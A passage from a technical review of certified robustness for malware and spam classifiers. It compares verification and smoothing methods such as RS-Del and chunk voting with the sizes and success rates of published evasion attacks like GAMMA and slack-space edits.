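if x and x′ agree outside Jm and g(F(x)) ≥ δ, then F(x′) ≥ 0.

An attacker then has to change features from at least two groups to evade a high-confidence verdict. The property is meant to counter attackers who can easily change several related features together. In the account detector, the share of tweets with links and the share with unique links would form a natural group, since the same extra tweets lower both.

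The paper's appendix describes redundancy as strictly stronger than high confidence, on the grounds that high confidence protects against changes to only one low-cost feature. But under the formula for high confidence, the attacker can change all of J at once, so if J contains all the groups, high confidence is the stronger property.

Small neighbourhood covers slight changes to every feature:

if d(x, x′) ≤ ε, then |F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ c·ε,

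where d is the largest change to any feature, measured in that feature's standard deviations. It is meant for an attacker who adjusts many features a little. It also covers features to which the other properties don't apply, such as how similar an account's tweets are to one another.

### A stable score can still lead to evasion

Stability by itself does not restrict the verdicts. Dividing every score by 100 makes each feature 100 times as stable but leaves the verdicts unchanged, because a verdict depends only on the score's sign. Small neighbourhood has the same weakness. High confidence and redundancy hold automatically if no input reaches the probability δ.

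These properties are therefore useful only if the classifier also gives real malware high scores. Ordinary training encourages this, because the loss penalises low-confidence predictions as well as wrong ones. An input is protected against a change to one stable feature if its original score is at least c, and against changes to all low-cost features if its original probability is at least δ. Although the proof covers all inputs, the share of malware that meets these thresholds must be measured on a test set, and it can fall as malware changes.

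### Training with counterexamples

Chen's team builds the classifier from rules instead of ordinary trees. Each rule has a list of conditions and a score, and the classifier adds up the scores of all the rules whose conditions are true. A tree is a special case in which exactly one rule is true for each input. Training alternates between a "booster", which adds trees to improve accuracy, and a "fixer", which restores the required properties:

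1. The booster adds a tree and rewrites each path from root to leaf as a rule.
2. A verifier uses an integer program to look for two inputs that violate a property. The programs described earlier search for one evading input, whereas this one searches for a pair.
3. If it finds a pair, the fixer writes each input's score as a sum of adjustable rule scores. The property then becomes an inequality between these sums.
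4. The fixer retrains the classifier for one pass through the data, subject to the inequality. It temporarily replaces the true-or-false conditions with smooth functions, so that gradient descent can adjust the thresholds as well as the scores.
5. It turns the conditions back into true-or-false tests and runs the verifier again.

The loop ends when the verifier proves that no violation exists. The guarantee comes from this proof, so flaws in the retraining can reduce accuracy or prevent the loop from finishing, but they can't produce a false certificate.

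### One iteration on two features

The paper illustrates the loop with a small spam-account classifier that uses two features, the share of tweets with links and the number of followers. The share of links is supposed to be stable with c = 1.

| Rule | Share of tweets with links | Followers | Score before | Score after one iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | below 0.285 | below 1,429.5 | −1.71 | −1.71 |
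| R1 | below 0.285 | 1,429.5 or more | −0.27 | −0.11 |
| R2 | 0.285 or more | below 104.5 | −0.59 | −0.59 |
| R3 | 0.285 or more | 104.5 or more | 1.04 | 0.89 |

The verifier finds an account with 2,000 followers. If 90 per cent of its tweets have links, R3 applies and the account is flagged with a score of 1.04. If the share falls to 22.3 per cent, R1 applies and the score is −0.27. The difference is 1.31, which is more than 1. The fixer therefore adds the constraint

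|R3 − R1| ≤ 1

and retrains. The new scores are 0.89 and −0.11, exactly 1 apart.

The classifier is still not stable. For an account with 500 followers, the same change switches between R3 and R0, whose scores are 2.60 apart. With 50 followers, it switches between R2 and R0, which are 1.12 apart. Each of these violations needs its own constraint in a later iteration.

Retraining also moves the thresholds slightly, by different amounts in different rules. R0 now applies to link shares below about 0.297, and R3 to those of about 0.269 or more. An account with 500 followers and a share of 0.28 meets the conditions of both, so its score is 0.89 − 1.71 = −0.82. The rules no longer form a tree, so the fixer has more freedom than if it could change only the leaf scores.

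In this example, stability alone does not prevent evasion. With the original thresholds, scores of 0.5 for R3 and −0.5 for the other three rules would make the link share stable, but a spammer could make any flagged account evade the classifier by lowering that share. Protection requires further rules that use features that are harder to change and that add enough to the scores of spam accounts to keep them flagged.

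### Results on three detection tasks

| Task | Training examples | Test examples | Features | Low-cost features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pages that secretly mine cryptocurrency | 2,800 | 1,200 | 7 | 1 |
| Twitter spam accounts | 36,000 | 4,000 | 15 | 8 |
| Twitter spam links | 295,870 | 126,801 | 25 | 4 |

The main result is a spam-account classifier that has all five properties, including monotonicity. Compared with an ordinary XGBoost ensemble that has none of them, its true-positive rate (the share of spam accounts it catches) is 5.4 percentage points lower and its false-positive rate is 0.1 points higher. Redundancy can't apply to the mining pages, because it requires two groups of low-cost features and the mining pages have only one such feature.

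For monotonicity alone, the method performed as well as or better than techniques designed for monotonic classifiers. Those techniques can't enforce the other four properties. None of the models trained on local versions of the properties provided the global guarantees.

Three spam-account classifiers trained for stability show the effect of a stricter limit. The second column is calculated from c with the logistic function.

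| Stability constant c | Probability needed to withstand a change to one stable feature | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.97% | 86.0% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 83.5% | 3.1% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 83.3% | 2.9% |

Reducing c from 8 to 4 lowers the detection rate by 2.5 points and raises the false alarm rate by one point. Reducing it further to 2 gives a stronger guarantee and changes both rates by only 0.2 points, which is fewer than ten accounts in this test set.

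Training for one property sometimes produced others. The account classifier trained for redundancy was also stable and had the high-confidence property, and the link classifier trained for stability also had the small-neighbourhood property. The account classifier with all five properties had a higher AUC than the one trained only for monotonicity. The researchers attribute this to the order in which they introduced the features, so it doesn't show that extra constraints improve detection.

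That order saved time, because the search for counterexamples is the slowest part of training. For the five-property classifier, the first tree used only features that no property restricts. The next two left out the low-cost features, the following two left out the monotonic ones, and the sixth and last used everything. A tree that doesn't use a feature can't violate a property that concerns only changes to that feature, so there were fewer violations to find and fix. Another shortcut is to enforce stability on each new tree separately. If each of ten trees is stable with a constant of c/10, their sum is stable with c.

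### Who decides which features are expensive?

The proofs take the analyst's list of low-cost features as given. If attackers can easily change a feature left off the list, the high-confidence property still holds mathematically but doesn't prevent them from evading the detector by changing that feature.

A wrong judgement about monotonicity can help attackers. The account classifier treats more followers as a sign of a genuine user, because accounts with many followers are expensive to buy. The property therefore guarantees that extra followers never make an account look more suspicious. If followers became cheap, spammers could buy them with no risk of raising their accounts' suspicion scores.

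The researchers based some of their judgements on measurements. They collected 6,125 advertisements for Twitter accounts and found that usernames of up to four characters affected the price more than longer ones did, so they treated username length as a low-cost feature only from five characters upwards. But prices change, and a new list of low-cost features requires new proofs and possibly new training. Gimenez and colleagues likewise call their monotonic malware detectors certifiably robust only if the analysis of attackers' abilities is kept up to date.

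Every certificate assumes a threat model, but when the assumption is a list of low-cost features, a security analyst can at least check it. An analyst who is unsure can add more features to the list, although this leaves the classifier with less evidence it can rely on. If every feature were on the list, a classifier that confidently judged one input malicious would have to flag all possible inputs.

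### Verifying larger tree ensembles

More recent work on tree ensembles usually treats sensitivity, or whether changing a few chosen features can alter the output, as a question of fairness, where the chosen features are attributes such as race and sex. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025), for example, treats global robustness as a form of fairness. The same tools can search for evasions if the chosen features are ones that are easy for an attacker to change.

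*Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles* (Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) examined whether such changes can switch an ensemble from one confident verdict to another, and proved the problem NP-hard. *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (Varshney, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) showed that it remains NP-hard for trees with a single split. The stability constants of the three-stump detector took only a subtraction each. Sensitivity is harder to verify, probably because a large change in the score isn't enough to alter the verdict. The other features also have to bring the score close enough to the threshold, and finding values that do so can require searching through many combinations.

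Even so, the tool by Varshney and colleagues handled ensembles of up to 800 trees with eight levels of splits. They also found that the counterexamples from earlier tools often lie far from any real data, and changed the search to favour realistic ones. It isn't obvious which kind is better for training a detector. Repairing violations that no real file would produce may reduce accuracy for no benefit. But attackers can create files unlike any in the training data, and a proof that leaves out unusual inputs no longer covers every input.

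A single counterexample also doesn't show how common violations are. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* describes XCount, a tool that estimates how many regions of the input space contain a violation. With a limit of 30 minutes per problem, XCount solved 1,552 of 3,194 test problems, while the best existing tool solved 721. XCount solved fewer than half of the problems with more than 400 distinct split conditions.

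### What carries over to executables and PDFs

The training loop needs only a list of numerical features, so in principle it could train a detector on EMBER's features or on PDF paths. Features that record the DOS header fields Windows ignores, for example, would clearly be easy for an attacker to change.

One obstacle is scale, because the integer program may become too slow with many more features. The three tasks have 7 to 25 features, whereas the current EMBER list has 2,568 and Chen and colleagues' PDF classifier has 3,514. Another obstacle is that, according to Gimenez and colleagues, attackers can easily change almost every static feature of a program at least partly, so few features would be left to support a confident verdict. Treating a feature as low-cost also assumes that attackers can both raise and lower it, which is too pessimistic for features they can only raise. Monotonicity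 suits those features better, and it is still the property used in recent malware research. In the experiments for *More Is Never Less*, an attack on the five neural detectors without this constraint evaded four of them on every file tried and the fifth on 307 of 466 files.

PDFs may be the better match. If each of the 42 subtrees under the root formed its own group, redundancy would mean that no edit within a single subtree could make a confidently flagged PDF look benign. This would cover insertions, deletions and replacements together, whereas Chen and colleagues' properties A and B treat insertions and deletions separately. It would also hold for every confidently flagged PDF, including any created after the classifier was trained.

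## What does a certificate on extracted features say about the file?

The certificates for tree ensembles, monotonic classifiers and the PDF network apply to lists of numbers extracted from files, but an attacker edits the files themselves. Huang and colleagues avoid this mismatch in RS-Del by counting edits to the file's bytes. With extracted features, a certificate protects a file only if the features of every edited version lie inside the set that the proof covers.

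Write φ for the procedure that turns a file into features, E(x) for the files that the attacker can make from x, and S for the feature vectors that the certificate covers. The certificate carries over to the file if

φ(x′) is in S for all x′ in E(x).

A certificate on extracted features shows that the classifier gives every feature vector in a set S the same verdict. If S contains the features of a file x and of every edited version of x, then the edited files all get the same verdict as x. Gimenez and colleagues apply the same condition to monotonic detectors when they require that no transformation lowers a feature. In their case, S is the set of all vectors whose features are at least as high as those of x.

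S often contains vectors that no working file produces, such as one with 4.3 sections. Like the broken programs in a neighbourhood of files, these vectors make certificates harder to obtain but do not weaken the proof. They also make a missing certificate harder to interpret. Feature extraction is generally not reversible, as Gimenez and colleagues note, so an attacker who finds an evading vector may be unable to build a file that produces it.

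It is much worse if an easy edit moves the file's features outside S, because the certificate then gives little protection.

### One added section

The program in this example and the ranges in the table are invented. The program has 400,000 bytes in four sections. Zeros make up 30 per cent of its bytes, and its entropy is 6 bits per byte. An attacker adds a section of 100,000 zeros, which has no effect when the program runs.

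| Feature | Before | After | Range in the dataset | Change as a share of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File size in bytes | 400,000 | 500,000 | 0 to 5,000,000 | 2% |
| Number of sections | 4 | 5 | 0 to 20 | 5% |
| Entropy in bits per byte | 6.00 | 5.08 | 0 to 8 | 11% |
| Share of zero bytes | 30% | 44% | 0 to 100% | 14% |

Even a certificate that let every feature change by 10 per cent of its range would not cover this edit. The shares of all the other byte values also fall by a fifth, and any yes-or-no feature that the new section switches on changes by its full range.

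A better approach is to work out the limits from the edit itself. If a file has n bytes and the attacker adds at most k, a byte value with an original share of s ends up with a share between

s·n/(n + k) and (s·n + k)/(n + k).

In the example, whatever the new section contains, the share of zeros must lie between 24 and 44 per cent, the file size must be between 400,000 and 500,000, and the section count must be 4 or 5. If every other feature had similar limits, a certificate for the resulting box would also hold for the file. The cost-aware boxes for tree ensembles also give each feature its own interval, but an analyst chooses the widths.

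Such a box would be hard to certify. It includes a vector in which all 256 byte shares are at their upper limits and add up to 5,200 per cent. A verifier could exclude this vector if it were given the constraint that the shares must add up to 100 per cent. Until recently, VNN-LIB, the standard language for stating verification problems, could not express such linear constraints. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second version that addresses this.

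### Verified networks on program features

*Case Study* (Robinette, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2024) applied two general-purpose verifiers to small neural networks trained on the BODMAS collection. The networks classified each program from 2,381 extracted features, and all were about 99 per cent accurate. For 100 randomly chosen programs, the verifiers checked whether the verdict could change if each feature moved by a small share of its range. The table gives certified accuracy for the largest network, which had one hidden layer of 16 neurons, using the verifier that proved more. Each check took about half a second.

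| Features that may change | Smallest limit | Middle limit | Largest limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,381 | 100% (at 0.01% of the range) | 71% (at 0.05%) | 34% (at 0.1%) |
| Continuous and discrete | 100% (at 0.01%) | 100% (at 0.05%) | 100% (at 0.1%) |
| Discrete only | 100% (at 0.1%) | 99% (at 0.5%) | 92% (at 1%) |
| Continuous only | 100% (at 1%) | 96% (at 5%) | 82% (at 10%) |

The high figures in the last three rows apply to very few real edits. Robinette and colleagues list 5 continuous and 34 discrete features, and these tests hold all other features fixed. File size belongs to a separate "memory-related" group, so adding a single byte to the program takes it outside the certified set.

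The tests in the first row let file size change but rule out other simple edits. Each limit is 0.1 per cent of the feature's range, so a count can rise by one only if its range is at least 1,000. The certificate therefore excludes adding one section unless some program in the dataset has about 1,000 of them. A yes-or-no feature can't change at all, yet the ranges in the memory-related group reach 4 billion, which allows a change of 4 million.

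Robinette and colleagues acknowledge that a tiny change to a yes-or-no feature doesn't correspond to any real change in the file, but they expect each box to contain some meaningful vectors. The boxes probably contain few, because most of the features are counts or categories. The 34 per cent in the first row also doesn't show that attackers can evade the network on the other files, because an evading vector may need fractional changes in hundreds of features that take only whole values in real programs.

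### Malware as images

Robinette and colleagues also verified networks that classify pictures of malware. Each byte of a program becomes the grey level of one pixel, and software then shrinks the picture to 64 by 64 pixels. The dataset, Malimg, has 9,339 pictures from 25 malware families. With the same verifier, certified accuracy on 125 pictures was 90 to 94 per cent when every pixel could change by one grey level out of 255, and 64 to 82 per cent for three levels.

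These certificates apply to the malware family that a network predicts. Malimg contains no benign programs, so the networks don't classify files as malicious or benign, and predicting the wrong family isn't an evasion.

The certified changes also don't match edits to a file. If content appended to a program makes it a quarter longer and the picture keeps its width, the original program fills only about the top 51 of the 64 rows after shrinking. Most pixels then represent different bytes from before, and many will change by far more than three grey levels.

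Malware classifiers have since become a standard test for verification software. The annual competition for neural-network verifiers has a benchmark called MalBeWare, which was in the main track in 2025 and 2026 (Ladner and colleagues; Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026 it had three networks and 150 problems, with about 100 seconds per problem. The networks have about 4,000 inputs, and the smallest has about 102,000 parameters. A network that connects 4,096 pixels directly to 25 families has 4,096 × 25 + 25 = 102,425 parameters, so the benchmark very probably uses the Malimg networks and, if so, also tests family names.

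The winning verifier in 2026 solved 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track problems across all subjects, but a faster verifier doesn't add any file edits to the certified set. Verifiers also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample, and they hope to eventually require tools to provide proofs. *A Malware Detection Model as a Benchmark for Neural Network Verification* (2026) provides another model and set of problems in the same standard formats.

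### Smoothing over program features

Giri and colleagues use smoothing to compute a Euclidean radius around a file's EMBER features, but their formula has no valid proof for their type of noise. Even if it did, the certified set would be too small to cover most file edits.

They trained a tree ensemble of 100 trees on 80 per cent of their data. The malware consisted of 26,452 programs from a public repository, and the benign programs came from Windows, GitHub and another public dataset. For each malicious training program that an ordinary ensemble caught, they added 15 altered copies. The radius is

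0.3 × Φ⁻¹(p),

where p is the lower limit on the winning verdict's share and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. With 50 copies and 99.9 per cent confidence, a unanimous vote gives a p of at most about 84 per cent, so the radius can't exceed about 0.30. The radii that Giri and colleagues plot for several thousand rewritten malicious files all lie below this ceiling.

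If the features keep their original units, adding one byte to a file increases the file size by 1 and moves the feature vector a distance of at least 1. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation, known as standardizing, would shrink this step. But it would increase the step from switching a yes-or-no feature on or off from 1 to at least 2, because the standard deviation of such a feature is never more than 0.5.

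The test attack was a tool that rewrites a program's code without changing what the program does. A rewrite could stay within the radius if it only slightly altered the byte shares, but not if it also changed the number of readable strings. To show that the changes were small, Giri and colleagues report that most rewritten files had a cosine similarity of over 99 per cent with the originals. This doesn't show that the rewritten files were inside the certified set, because cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. For example, a file with 400,000 bytes and 4 sections and another with 500,000 bytes and 5 sections have a cosine similarity of exactly 100 per cent on these two features, although the vectors are 100,000 apart.

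The large differences in the experiments come not from the rewriting tool but from noise that the researchers added to the feature vectors afterwards.

| Feature groups with added noise | Rewritten malware caught, ordinary ensemble | Rewritten malware caught, smoothed ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.80% | 99.86% |
| 10% | 94.77% | 99.86% |
| 20% | 91.92% | 99.78% |
| 40% | 84.14% | 99.60% |

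The smoothed ensemble was trained on similar noise, so its better performance is unsurprising. But an attacker can't add noise to the features directly, and the experiment doesn't show that editing a working program could produce these vectors.

Giri and colleagues repeated the experiment with MalConv, adding noise to the learned numbers that represent each byte. When they corrupted 40 per cent of the bytes, ordinary MalConv's accuracy fell to 65.54 per cent, compared with 94.76 per cent for the smoothed version. Ordinary MalConv still caught all the malware and lost accuracy by flagging benign files, so this wasn't evasion either. Corruption on that scale would also stop most programs from running.

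### Why PDF paths are easier

Gao and Yan's CertRob applies smoothing to PDF features. According to Giri and colleagues, it restricts the smoothing with constraints on the features and sets priorities with Shapley values, which measure how much each feature contributes to a verdict. It is meant to resist changes to the feature vector and edits to the PDF itself.

Whether such a certificate covers real edits depends on the features and distance measure it uses. In Chen and colleagues' PDF network, which uses binary path features, inserting content under /Root/Pages can change up to 1,195 features from 0 to 1. To cover all such insertions, an L0 certificate would have to allow 1,195 changed features, and an L2 certificate would need a radius of √1195, about 34.6. Even if p were 99.9 per cent, the usual formula for Gaussian noise would then require a standard deviation of about 11, which would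 obscure whether a feature was 0 or 1.

Chen and colleagues' boxes avoid this problem because each subtree has its own range of features, so every insertion in a subtree stays inside its box. The certificate therefore also holds for the file, provided that the path extractor reads the document's structure the same way as the victim's PDF reader. EMBER's byte shares can't be divided so simply, because adding content anywhere in a program can change all 256 of them.

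## How do certified radii for executables compare with real attacker edits?

RS-Del and chunk voting certify robustness to edits of the file itself, so their bounds are directly comparable to attackers' edits. Huang and colleagues ran five published attacks on malicious files from Sleipnir2 and measured the edit distance between the original and altered versions of 500 files.

| Attack | Main change | Median edit | Multiple of RS-Del's median radius (137 bytes) |
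|---|---|---|---|
| Header fields | Alters fields that don't affect how the program runs, such as section names | 17 bytes | 0.1 |
| DOS header | Alters bytes that modern Windows ignores | 58 bytes | 0.4 |
| Displaced code | Moves pieces of code to a new section | 17.2 KB | 130 |
| Slack space | Overwrites unused bytes between sections or in the overlay | 34.7 KB | 250 |
| Appended sections (GAMMA) | Adds sections taken from benign programs | 2.10 MB | 15,000 |

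At its best-known setting, RS-Del covers typical header edits but none of the larger attacks. Lowering the threshold to favour the malware class raises the median radius to at most 582 bytes, and the typical displaced-code edit is 30 times larger than that. Huang and colleagues call certification against edits of thousands or millions of bytes an open challenge.

The edits in the table are large partly because the researchers set no limit on the number of edits. Saha and colleagues allowed only 10 KB of appended content, and a white-box attack still evaded ordinary MalConv 82.5 per cent of the time. An attacker may not need megabytes, but even 10 KB is more than 70 times RS-Del's median radius.

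In Huang and colleagues' own tests, the header edits that RS-Del can certify against posed little threat to undefended MalConv. The DOS-header attack never succeeded, and the header-field attack succeeded at most 1 per cent of the time. Against Saha and colleagues' copy of MalConv, similar attacks succeeded 6 and 11 per cent of the time in black-box form and 16.5 and 26.5 per cent in white-box form. The certificates therefore rule out a real threat, but a smaller one than the attacks they don't cover.

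Hand-written rules are easier to break with small edits. In Huang and colleagues' test of rules for YARA, a tool widely used in industry, 83 per cent of the matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes. But a file that matches several rules stays flagged until the attacker breaks every match, and some of the matched bytes may be code that the program needs.

### Why deleting more bytes doesn't solve the problem

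With a threshold of one half, RS-Del's radius is at most about 0.69 divided by the share of bytes it keeps. To certify r edited bytes, it can keep at most about 0.69/r of the file. The table applies this limit to the three larger attacks, with the threshold lowered to one malicious vote in 20 in the last column.

| Edit to certify | Bytes kept | Left from a 1 MB file | Left with the lower threshold |
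|---|---|---|---|
| 17.2 KB | 1 in 25,000 | 40 | 174 |
| 34.7 KB | 1 in 50,000 | 20 | 86 |
| 2.10 MB | 1 in 3 million | 0.3 on average | 1.4 on average |

The highest deletion rate that Huang and colleagues tried, 99.9 per cent, would still leave about 1,000 bytes of a 1 MB file. At that rate, clean accuracy on Sleipnir2 had already fallen to 83.7 per cent, compared with 96.5 per cent at a deletion rate of 99.5 per cent. Forty bytes would not fill one of MalConv's 500-byte windows.

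The method fails completely for the 2.10 MB edit. About 72 per cent of the copies of a 1 MB file would be empty. The base classifier has to give every empty copy the same label, so the majority verdict would be the same for all files of that length.

Raising the deletion rate for longer files, as Huang and colleagues do for text in AdaptDel, allows larger certified radii for large programs but doesn't remove the limit. For a file of n bytes and a radius of r bytes, the base classifier can read about 0.69 × n/r bytes. Certifying edits to 1 per cent of a file would leave the classifier 69 bytes to read, whether the file is 100 KB or 100 MB long. If the classifier read 1,250 bytes of every file, the radius would reach 17.2 KB only for files longer than about 31 MB.

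### RS-Del under attacks larger than its radius

A detector may still catch a file edited beyond its certified radius, and attack tests give some idea of how often. Huang and colleagues attacked a version of RS-Del that deletes 97 per cent of the bytes, for which the radius can't exceed 22 bytes. They write that both header attacks tend to fall within the certificates, but even the 58-byte edit is outside this radius. Their claim is true at a deletion rate of 99.5 per cent.

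White-box attacks on MalConv follow the gradient of its score. RS-Del counts votes from a base classifier, and this count has no gradient, so the researchers adapted the attacks to use the average of the base classifier's scores. They attacked each file five times and counted a success if any attempt worked. The test sets had 500 files from Sleipnir2 and 100 from VTFeed. In the table, "transferred" means that the researchers altered the files by attacking undefended MalConv, then tested them on RS-Del. All figures are attack success rates, so lower is better for the defender.

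| Attack | Dataset | Undefended MalConv | RS-Del, attacked directly | RS-Del, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced code, white-box | Sleipnir2 | 73.8% | 56.7% | 0.4% |
| Displaced code, white-box | VTFeed | 94.1% | 74.5% | 0% |
| Slack space, white-box | Sleipnir2 | 57.9% | 85.3% | 2.9% |
| Slack space, white-box | VTFeed | 96.0% | 43.9% | 1.0% |
| Appended sections, black-box | Sleipnir2 | 99.2% | 54.1% | 99.6% |
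| Appended sections, black-box | VTFeed | 76.2% | 100% | 100% |

Smoothing reduced the success rate of displaced-code attacks by 17 to 20 percentage points, although their edits are hundreds of times larger than the certified radius. But it made slack-space edits more successful on Sleipnir2 and appended sections more successful on VTFeed. Huang and colleagues suspect that these two attacks change so much of the file that they obscure the signs of malware.

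A calculation supports this for appended sections. If an attacker adds 2.1 MB to a program of 250,000 bytes, the original content makes up about 11 per cent of the new file. Random deletion removes original and added bytes at the same rate, so the original also makes up about 11 per cent of a typical shortened copy, whatever the deletion rate. The calculation doesn't explain why smoothing helped against slack-space edits on one dataset and hurt on the other.

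The transferred files show that the direct attack on Sleipnir2 was weak. Appended sections evaded RS-Del 54.1 per cent of the time when the attacker could query it, but 99.6 per cent when the attacker had prepared them against a different detector. Someone with direct access could use the prepared files too, so the lower figure is little evidence of RS-Del's resistance. Random variation in RS-Del's votes may have made the attack's search less effective. Slack-space edits and displaced code hardly transferred, which suggests that they depend on details of the detector they were made for.

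### Chunk voting under attack

Chunk voting can certify much larger edits when the attacker's bytes lie together. For example, a malicious program of 250,000 bytes splits into 489 chunks of 512 bytes, with one vote each. A slack-space edit of 34.7 KB, spread evenly over five gaps, touches at most 75 chunks, so 320 malicious votes are enough for a certificate. An insertion of 2.10 MB cannot be certified, because that would require a lead of more than 4,000 votes and the program has only 489.

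Gibert and colleagues attacked several MalConv-based detectors using 500 malicious files. Their genetic algorithm repeatedly altered the added bytes and kept the most successful versions. The table shows the share of files each detector still caught, and the last column shows the certified accuracy for the edits in each test.

| Attack | Undefended | RS-Del (3% deleted) | Chunk voting | Chunk voting, certified |
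|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 97.8% | 96.8% | – |
| 10,000 bytes in slack space and at the end | 85.0% | 73.8% | 95.8% | 95.4% |
| 4,096 bytes between headers and first section | 35.6% | 77.2% | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| Ten benign sections (GAMMA) | 26.2% | 91.8% | 96.2% | 93.4% |
| Content in enlarged gaps between sections (code caves) | 22.2% | 68.6% | 96.0% | 90.4% |
| All of these combined, with five benign sections | 33.0% | 66.0% | 85.2% | 81.6% |

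The last two columns give a narrow range for chunk voting's worst-case detection rate. It caught 85.2 per cent of the files under the combined attack, and the certificates show that changing the content of the payloads, while keeping their sizes and positions, could not push this below 81.6 per cent. The undefended detector has no such lower limit, so a better attack might evade it on every file.

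The comparison with RS-Del is unfair. Gibert and colleagues deleted 3 per cent of the bytes and say that this follows the original paper, but Huang and colleagues deleted 97 per cent in their attack tests and kept 3. At a deletion rate of 3 per cent, the certified radius is zero even with a unanimous vote. There is also little reason to expect smoothing to help, because each copy still contains about 97 per cent of the attacker's bytes. The experiment shows that light deletion is a poor defence, but not how RS-Del would have performed at the intended deletion rate.

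The advantage of chunk voting also depends on the network. With MalConvGCT and chunks of 2,048 bytes, it caught 93.0 per cent of the files after section injection, fewer than the undefended network's 93.8 per cent. Under the combined attack it caught 83.0 per cent, compared with 81.0 per cent for the undefended network, and its certified accuracy was 69.6 per cent. Chunks of 512 bytes raised the section-injection result to 94.6 per cent, with 92.0 per cent certified.

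### How large was the injected content?

The section-injection test probably used much smaller payloads than the GAMMA attack that defeated RS-Del, so its result probably doesn't answer that attack. Gibert and colleagues say they wanted to limit the injected content to twice the size of the original file. But their formula for the largest section divides the number of sections by the file's length, which gives a tiny fraction of a byte. If they meant to divide the length by the number of sections, ten sections could together be as long as the original file.

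Most of the payloads can't have been as long as the files they were added to, because chunk voting provides no certificates against insertions of that length, and 93.4 per cent of these files had a certificate. On the full test set, certified accuracy was 93.7 per cent for an insertion of 20 per cent of the file's length. The typical payload was therefore probably around a fifth of the file's length or less, though the paper doesn't report the actual sizes.

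The median GAMMA edit in Huang and colleagues' tests was 2.10 MB, more than twice the length of the largest file that Gibert and colleagues used, so none of those files could have a certificate covering an edit of that size. Gibert and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. In a separate test, they found that detection fell sharply once the injected benign content was as long as the original file.

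Settings like these affect an attack's measured success as much as the defence does. GAMMA evaded undefended MalConv in 24 per cent of attempts in Saha and colleagues' tests, about 72 per cent in Gibert and colleagues', and 76 and 99 per cent on Huang and colleagues' two datasets. The researchers used different training data, payloads and numbers of queries, so comparing success rates across papers can't show which defence is better.

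### Small edits scattered through the code

Chunk voting's guarantee is much weaker when the edited bytes are scattered. The 1 MiB example file is certified against overwriting one block of 448,000 bytes, but not against overwriting 8,600 bytes split into 1,000 fragments in different chunks.

Two attacks of this kind are displaced code and in-place code replacement, which swaps instructions for equivalent ones throughout a program. Gibert and colleagues tested neither, but Saha and colleagues tested both against DRSM, the version of chunk voting with a fixed number of windows. They allowed displaced code to change up to 1 per cent of the file. The table gives white-box success rates on 200 malicious files that each detector had caught before the attack.

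| Attack | MalConv | DRSM, 8 windows | DRSM, 12 windows | DRSM, 24 windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 KB appended | 82.5% | 7.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Slack space | 79.5% | 25.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Header fields | 26.5% | 17.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Most of the DOS header | 49.5% | 41.5% | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| Displaced code | 89.5% | 35.5% | 12.5% | 1.0% |
| In-place code replacement | 18.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 1.0% |

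DRSM resisted the scattered edits better than MalConv did, although its certificates don't cover them. Saha and colleagues suggest this is because the altered bytes are spread across several windows, so they have less influence on any single vote.

The figures for 24 windows need some caution. Very different attacks all succeeded on exactly two of the 200 files (1 per cent). Perhaps two files were so close to the threshold that almost any change was enough, and none of the attacks worked on the rest. The researchers computed the white-box attacks from the gradients of the base classifiers, because the vote has none. An attack designed to change the votes of enough windows with the fewest edits might do better.

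The header results show that the number of bytes changed is a poor guide to an edit's effect. Changing a few header bytes touches only one or two of DRSM-8's eight windows, yet it evaded the detector 17 per cent of the time. The files that evaded detection must have had narrow votes and therefore no certificate.

### Content longer than the original file

Monotonic detectors seem well suited to handling very large payloads, because added content can never lower their scores. Saha and colleagues tested a non-negative version of MalConv, and GAMMA evaded it 45.5 per cent of the time, more often than it evaded ordinary MalConv. This result shows a weakness in that version but doesn't contradict the proof, because they describe a constraint on the last layer only, which isn't enough to make a network monotonic.

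Gibert and colleagues confirm that the non-negative MalConv in Elastic's 2019 competition had a softmax output, which is the suspected reason for its failure. They could not reproduce the results of the original non-negative network, so they left it out of their comparison. The original network's strong published result against appended bytes still lacks independent confirmation.

### Attack sizes in 2025 and 2026

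*A New Formulation for Zeroth-Order Optimization of Adversarial EXEmples in Malware Detection* (Rando, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2026) presents ZEXE, an attack that evades detectors more often than earlier methods while injecting less than a third as much content. Cutting the 2.10 MB median for appended sections to a third would still leave 700 KB, about 5,000 times RS-Del's median radius.

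Chunk voting could benefit more from this trend toward smaller edits. *MiniMal* (Li et al., 2025) evaded three detectors more than 98 per cent of the time with perturbation rates below 40 per cent, 9 to 11 times lower than those of earlier methods. All the altered programs kept their functions when run in a sandbox. The earlier methods' perturbations would have been several times the length of the file, which no chunk-voting certificate can cover.

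Gibert and colleagues' detector had a certified accuracy of 88 per cent against a single insertion at a rate of 40 per cent, if that rate is a share of the original file's length. If it is a share of the edited file's length, the insertion is two-thirds of the original length, and certified accuracy was between 77 and 82 per cent. Certified accuracy would be lower against several separate changes.

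Comparing certified radii with the edits seen in attacks can be misleading, because researchers measure the size of an edit that was enough to evade a particular detector. An attacker who faces chunk voting has no reason to stop at 40 per cent if adding more content is easy. Keeping edits small matters mainly to attackers for whom a much larger file would be a problem, for example because it is harder to deliver or looks suspicious.

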